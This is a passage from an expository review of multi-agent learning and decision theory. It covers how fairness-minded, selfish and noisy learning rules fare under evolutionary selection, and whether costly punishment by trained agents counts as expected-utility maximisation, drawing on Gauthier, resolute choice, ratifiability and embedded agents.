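McAvoy and colleagues next let the learning rules compete in a very large population. Each learner had a fixed partner, and rules spread according to the average payoff they earned after a given number of learning steps, or opportunities to revise a policy. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation cost 1 and gave the partner 2, selfish learning won if selection acted after fewer than about 20 steps. With an intermediate number of steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. After about 60 steps, the fairness rule could spread from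 one learner in a thousand to the whole population.

A selfish learner always earned at least as much as its fairness-minded partner, but selfish learners still died out, for the same reason as the zero-determinant players that met Pavlov. When paired with a selfish learner, a fairness learner earned more than another selfish learner did, and fairness learners also did well with each other. Schipper's theorem about unstable learning rules doesn't cover the fairness rule, which uses the opponent's payoffs.

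With enough learning steps, the fairness rule also won in the stag hunt and in the version of chicken where both players do best by swerving. Selfish learning could persist in the hero game and in the version of chicken where players do best by taking turns. Selfish pairs already reach a high total payoff in those games. One player may get much more than the other, but selection depends only on a rule's average payoff, so this inequality doesn't put selfish learning at a disadvantage.

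The result depends on only two rules competing. McAvoy and colleagues also chose σ separately for each game, usually to maximise the fairness learner's payoff against a selfish learner, though they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. These results don't show how the rule would fare against an exploiter trained to take advantage of its concern for the total payoff.

The experiment with human players described earlier provides some independent support for the role of fairness. Over all 60 rounds, participants cooperated 70.3% of the time with the strongly generous program and 29.6% with the strongly extortionate one. With milder versions of the two programs, the rates were 64.8% and 39.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In simulations of the strong versions, selfish learners came to cooperate with both programs, while fairness learners cooperated fully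 only with the generous one.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* that the extortionate programs in their experiment outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. Participants reduced the extortioners' earnings by refusing to cooperate. They may have been following something like the fairness rule, or they may have been holding out for better terms.

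### Selfish learners with changing partners

The fairness rule had an advantage partly because two selfish learners do badly together. Selfish learners can do better if they keep switching partners. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) gave 1,000 naive gradient learners random memory-one policies and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. When each learner kept the same partner, the average payoff fell to slightly above 1. When the learners changed partners at random after every update, the average fell at first, then rose to 3 as they all learned to cooperate, even though each still followed only its own payoff.

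The same thing happened when learners tried small random changes instead of calculating gradients. In a version of the game where taking turns pays most, a large population with changing partners also learned to take turns. Small groups did not reliably reach the best outcome, and the researchers found no simple rule for how large a group must be to do so. The number of updates each learner needed stayed finite as the population grew.

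Changing partners isn't always enough to make selfish learners cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin's naive learners with equal learning rates all ended up defecting. Their policies depended only on the opponent's last action, while those of McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin also depended on the learner's own. The two studies also used different payoffs, so it isn't clear which difference matters. But if selfish learners can reach full cooperation by themselves, the fairness rule has much less room to outperform them, so its success in the 2022 study may not carry over to populations whose members change partners often.

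### When imprecise learning pays

Learners can also differ in how closely they follow their own payoffs. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026), players repeatedly compare their current action with the alternative, assuming that the opponent's action stays the same. If the alternative would change a player's payoff by Δ, the player switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

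The parameter β is the player's sensitivity. A player with β = 0 switches actions at random, while one with a very high β nearly always chooses the better action. Couto and colleagues treated β as an inherited trait that evolves much more slowly than the players' actions.

Higher sensitivity can be a disadvantage in chicken. In one example, both players get 1 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. The model gives these average payoffs for the row player.

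| | Opponent's β = 2 | Opponent's β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| β = 16 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When the two players differ, the less sensitive one earns 0.74 and the other 0.63. Suppose the less sensitive player is swerving while the other goes straight. Going straight would lower its payoff by only 0.1, so it does so 45% of the times it reconsiders. Both players are then going straight, and the more sensitive player gives way 83% of the times it reconsiders. Once it does, the less sensitive player has the higher payoff and would lose 0.5 by swerving, so it is less likely to switch back. Its imprecision works like a weak commitment, because it sometimes takes an immediate loss that leads the opponent to yield.

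Each player does best with the opposite sensitivity from its opponent, much as in Hutter's comparison of learners in the game of chicken. When sensitivity evolved from zero in this example, it rose and then settled at about 5.58, where mutants with slightly higher or lower sensitivity could not invade.

In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, sensitivity kept increasing, so players became better at choosing defection and the average payoff fell. The exceptions were games where a player gains little by defecting against a cooperator but loses much more by cooperating with a defector. In these games, an imprecise opponent cooperates more often with a cooperator than with a defector, because defecting against a cooperator gains it little. This makes its behaviour somewhat reciprocal, so occasional cooperation can be worthwhile.

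In some stag hunts, but only those where hare was the safer choice, the population split into two types. Sensitivity to payoffs first approached 3.01, after which both more and less sensitive mutants could invade. One group evolved to act almost at random, while the other responded closely to its payoffs. Two highly sensitive players tend to settle on hare in these games, but a player acting almost at random sometimes hunts stag, and a sensitive partner then joins in. Average payoffs eventually rose after the split. Where stag was safer, greater sensitivity helped both players, and sensitivity kept increasing.

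These results come from large populations, with 10,000 or 20,000 individuals in the simulations and an infinite number in the mathematical analysis. Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules. Each favoured limited sensitivity in some games, though not always the same ones, and most often in games with more than one equilibrium. The researchers also briefly examined repeated games in which players chose between tit-for-tat and constant defection. Depending on how much players valued the future, sensitivity could increase without limit or settle at a finite value, or the population could split into different types.

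## Whether these policies still maximise expected utility

Standard expected-utility theory requires an agent to choose the option whose outcomes, weighted by probability, are worth the most to it. An agent that accepts a loss to punish another may or may not meet this requirement, depending on whether its options are single acts or whole policies.

### A responder that turns down two dollars

The small ultimatum game that Hutter studied is a convenient test case because it has only one round. A responder trained with LOLA can learn to reject unequal offers, which are offers of $2 out of $10. If it rejects half of them, a proposer that has learned this will split the money equally, so the responder will get $5 instead of $2.

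But unequal offers still arrive occasionally, perhaps because the proposer is experimenting. The responder can then take $2 or get nothing, and half the time it gets nothing.

On one reading, selection has favoured an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, since the responder didn't take a better act that was available. The responder would then be a counterexample to the idea that successful agents are maximisers. On the other reading, the maximisation still happens, but in the outer optimiser, which selected the policy for its return. The responder carries out that policy.

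### Constrained maximisation and resolute choice

The philosopher David Gauthier defended agents rather like this one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier's "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever doing so would increase their utility. A "constrained maximiser" keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are likely to keep them too, and otherwise maximises as usual. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility one can get in dealings with similar people. Second, it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it.

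The first step depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions. Take a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in a population where half the people are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained maximiser into cooperating. In all other cases, both players defect. Constrained maximisers then average 1 + p − q/2 and straightforward maximisers 1 + 2q, so constrained maximisers do better if p is more than 2.5 times q.

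Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* examines two opposing arguments that Gauthier presented about agents who can see each other's dispositions. The first, which Gauthier rejected, favours straightforward maximisation because defecting yields more utility if the other player's choice is taken as given. In the second, the other player's choice depends on the agent's own disposition, so the constrained maximiser does better. Naive learners and learning-aware agents differ in much the same way.

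Gauthier's second step is more controversial. Parfit (2001) states it this way: an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is rational to have. According to a review of the essay collection *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Parfit used examples to argue that this is not always true. Suppose someone pays you a fortune to become disposed to walk home in the rain. Acquiring the disposition makes sense, but once you have the money, walking home in the rain only gets you wet. The responder seems to be in the same position once the $2 has been offered.

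Others in this debate hold that a person should instead change their preferences so that they most want to retaliate. A Reciprocator is roughly such an agent, because its designers reward it for retaliating.

A different defence is based on plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, last revised 2025) describes cases where each choice seems to serve a person well but the series serves them badly. A sophisticated chooser responds by making only plans it expects to carry out. Before the ultimatum game, it predicts that it will accept $2, so it can't plan to refuse, and it gets $2. A resolute chooser adopts the better plan of refusing $2 and keeps to it, which gets it $5 if the proposer knows this. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, argues that the standard theory leaves people with a second-best outcome because it doesn't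 let them treat rules as real constraints on choice.

This is more convincing for promises than for threats. Suppose one player in a prisoner's dilemma moves first, and cooperates only because the other has resolved to reciprocate. By keeping to the plan, the second player gets 3, which is less than the 5 it could take but more than the 1 it would have had without the plan. The responder that refuses $2 gets nothing, which is less than it would have had without a plan. Gauthier later accepted a distinction of this kind and stopped defending people who carry out failed threats. So the case for refutation is stronger for an agent that keeps cooperating when it could safely defect than for one that punishes.

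### Moving the maximisation to the outer optimiser

Game theorists can easily describe the responder as a maximiser. They often treat a complete plan for a game as a single choice, and a plan to refuse half of all unequal offers is worth $5 against a proposer that adapts. No plan is worth more, so the responder's plan is a policy-level best response.

This description also implies how often the responder should refuse unequal offers. Any refusal rate above three eighths deters a proposer that only wants money. If proposers sometimes make unequal offers by mistake, each additional refusal costs the responder $2 and deters no one further, so the best policy refuses only slightly more than three eighths of them. Anyone who thinks training maximises the policy's return would have to explain a responder that refuses every time.

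An agent may also use one decision theory to choose its acts while its overseer uses another to score them. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies this case for an agent that tries to get the highest score from its overseer. Oesterheld works out which of the two theories describes the agent's behaviour in which situations.

But relocation is a good answer only if the outer optimiser really does maximise the policy's return. When several agents learn together, each one's target moves as the others change, and their joint updates may climb a function that is nobody's return. In the tandem game, where the riders pedal with forces x and y, two naive learners' updates climb

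−(x + y)² + 2x + 2y,

because its slope in x is the first rider's gradient and its slope in y is the second's. They stop at x + y = 1, where the riders' payoffs average zero. At x + y = ½, they would average 0.25.

In matching pennies, no function of the players' policies keeps rising as both players follow their own gradients. Let x and y be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of choosing heads exceed one half. If each game is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, the players' expected payoffs are 4xy and −4xy. The first player's gradient is 4y and the second's is −4x, so with very small steps the pair (x, y) travels around a circle. A function of x and y can't rise all the way around, because it must return to its starting value. Selection in large populations is another difficulty for the view that these policies maximise expected utility, since it can favour learning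 rules that aren't selfish.

A policy can also survive because nothing tests it. If equal offers become certain, the responder earns $5 whether or not it would refuse an unequal one, so we can't attribute the survival of its refusal policy to the outer optimiser.

Weis and colleagues analyse a related problem for their PPI agents, whose predictions shape the games they later train on. This process settles when the predictions fit the data, but the return may not be highest at that point. If the predictions fit perfectly, every action the agent takes has the same estimated return, but the data don't constrain its predictions about actions it never takes. To show that the agent's policy can count as a best response, the proof assumes the agent predicts that any untried action would bring the lowest possible reward from then on. That prediction would justify the policy, but the proof doesn't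 show that a trained network makes it.

### Ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond directly to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. One example is a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers couldn't tell which to expect, and the careful days would probably look better. But once people know that a type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, which lengthens its journeys and cancels some of the gain in safety.

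Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible 5. A predictor has already put 10 in the opaque box or left it empty. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both is better by 5 whatever the policy is. But the return of the whole policy is

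p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest if the agent always takes one box.

Suppose a Q-learner takes one box 90% of the time. It learns that taking one box yields about 9 and taking both yields about 14, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both estimates fall. The estimate for taking both remains higher, so the agent ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

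Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every act it takes is optimal given that the agent is following that policy. In this example, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. They proved that if a value-based learner, such as a Q-learner, converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps encountering. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on, and that it eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but in some environments the learner's policy never converges.

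If the learner stops exploring, the requirement is weaker. The acts it still takes must be equally good, but its estimates of the others can be inaccurate, so it can go on taking one box. For example, it might have taken both boxes only early in training, when it nearly always did so and the opaque box was nearly always empty. It would then have concluded that taking both was worth about 5.

The theorem covers learners that estimate the value of acts, and Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients for later work, but we can work out the gradient in this simple example. Shifting probability from taking two boxes to taking one changes the agent's return by −5 per unit if the predictor doesn't react, and the predictor's reaction adds 10. The true slope is therefore 5, but an ordinary policy gradient includes only the −5 and leads the agent to take both boxes. LOLA's extra term is meant to include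 the other side's reaction.

To learn a commitment reliably, an agent therefore needs training that compares whole policies or accounts for how others will respond. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. The evolution strategies that trained the Good Shepherd already do this by scoring each policy on the reward it receives while the opponent learns.

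The theorem covers only situations the learner keeps encountering. A value-based responder that keeps receiving unequal offers will learn to accept them, because $2 is more than nothing. If its refusals stop such offers early enough, the theorem no longer covers that situation, and its policy of refusing them can persist. Such a learner is therefore more likely to retain costly punishment if it rarely has to carry it out.

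### Agents that predict themselves

Some apparent sacrifices may in fact maximise expected utility at the level of the individual act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an "embedded" agent, which uses one model to predict both its own actions and its environment. Its own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will choose. Decision theorists call this evidential reasoning, as opposed to causal reasoning, which counts only what the choice brings about.

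Suppose two such agents play prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and care only about the current round. Each thinks that the other may be an exact copy of itself. If it gives this a probability of s, and an unrelated partner would cooperate with probability y, then cooperating is worth

2s + 2(1 − s)y

and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − s)y. The agent therefore cooperates if s is above one half. With these payoffs, the opponent's degree of reciprocity would have to pass the same threshold to make cooperation pay in a repeated game. Here, though, neither agent influences the other's move.

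The agents can learn that they are alike. Suppose each starts with a probability s of 0.1 that its partner is like it, and thinks that an unrelated partner has an even chance of defecting in each round. Both defect at first, and s rises each time their moves match. After four rounds it reaches 0.64, so they cooperate from the fifth round on. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that the agents defect for a limited time and then cooperate forever if their initial belief is strong enough, and always defect otherwise.

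Meulemans and colleagues call mutual cooperation here a subjective embedded equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a player would gain by defecting if the other's move stayed the same. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, which can link its acts to those of others, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about acts that nobody takes. For example, two agents that always cooperate never find out whether the other would have defected along with them. In a stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, all the agents use the same account of how their policies are related, but the theory takes that account as given.

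Whether the cooperating twins maximise expected utility depends on whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way. Causal decision theorists think it shouldn't. A value-based learner wouldn't learn to cooperate. Bell and colleagues point out that a policy playing a symmetric game against itself is ratifiable only if the pair forms a Nash equilibrium. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect.

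In the ultimatum game, a responder that uses embedded reasoning still accepts an offer of $2. It chooses each act in light of everything it has already seen, and once the offer has arrived, accepting is worth $2 and refusing is worth nothing. Meulemans and colleagues mention decision theories that evaluate whole policies but leave them out because they are hard to formalise in this setting.

### Observations that would separate the views

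An agent that maximises expected utility act by act will give up reward to punish another agent only if it expects to gain more later. It should stop punishing when the punishment can no longer influence anyone, such as in a known last round or against an opponent it knows won't adapt. SHAPER behaved this way when it switched to constant defection against a frozen learner. The language models trained with Advantage Alignment mostly kept cooperating in their tenth and last round, although their training formula may explain that.

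An agent that keeps punishing in these situations isn't maximising expected utility with each act, but this alone doesn't show whether the outer optimiser is maximising it instead. To find out, experimenters would have to train the agent further in each situation and see whether the costly punishment persists.

| Situation | An agent that maximises act by act | A policy that further training there has optimised for return |
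|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Doesn't punish | Punishes only if opponents learn of this and adapt |
| Opponent known not to adapt | Doesn't punish | Doesn't punish |
| Punishment can't influence anyone | Doesn't punish | Doesn't punish |

The views differ in the last round because an opponent that trains against a fixed policy can learn how that policy ends each game. A threat to punish at the end can then raise the policy's return, even though carrying out the threat never does. Experimenters could remove this advantage by pairing the agent with frozen partners. If the agent then met defections often, lost reward each time it punished one, and kept punishing them even after long training, relocation would fail too, because neither the agent nor its training would be maximising its return.

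All of these tests require the agent to be able to tell which situation it is in. A network that doesn't keep track of the rounds might punish in the last one because it acts as if another will follow. Experimenters could show the agent how many rounds remain and vary the length of the games during training, so that this information is useful. They should also record its behaviour before and after the further training. If the agent punishes frozen partners at first and then gradually stops, it may never have encountered such partners before, and the original punishment would be poor evidence against either kind of maximisation.
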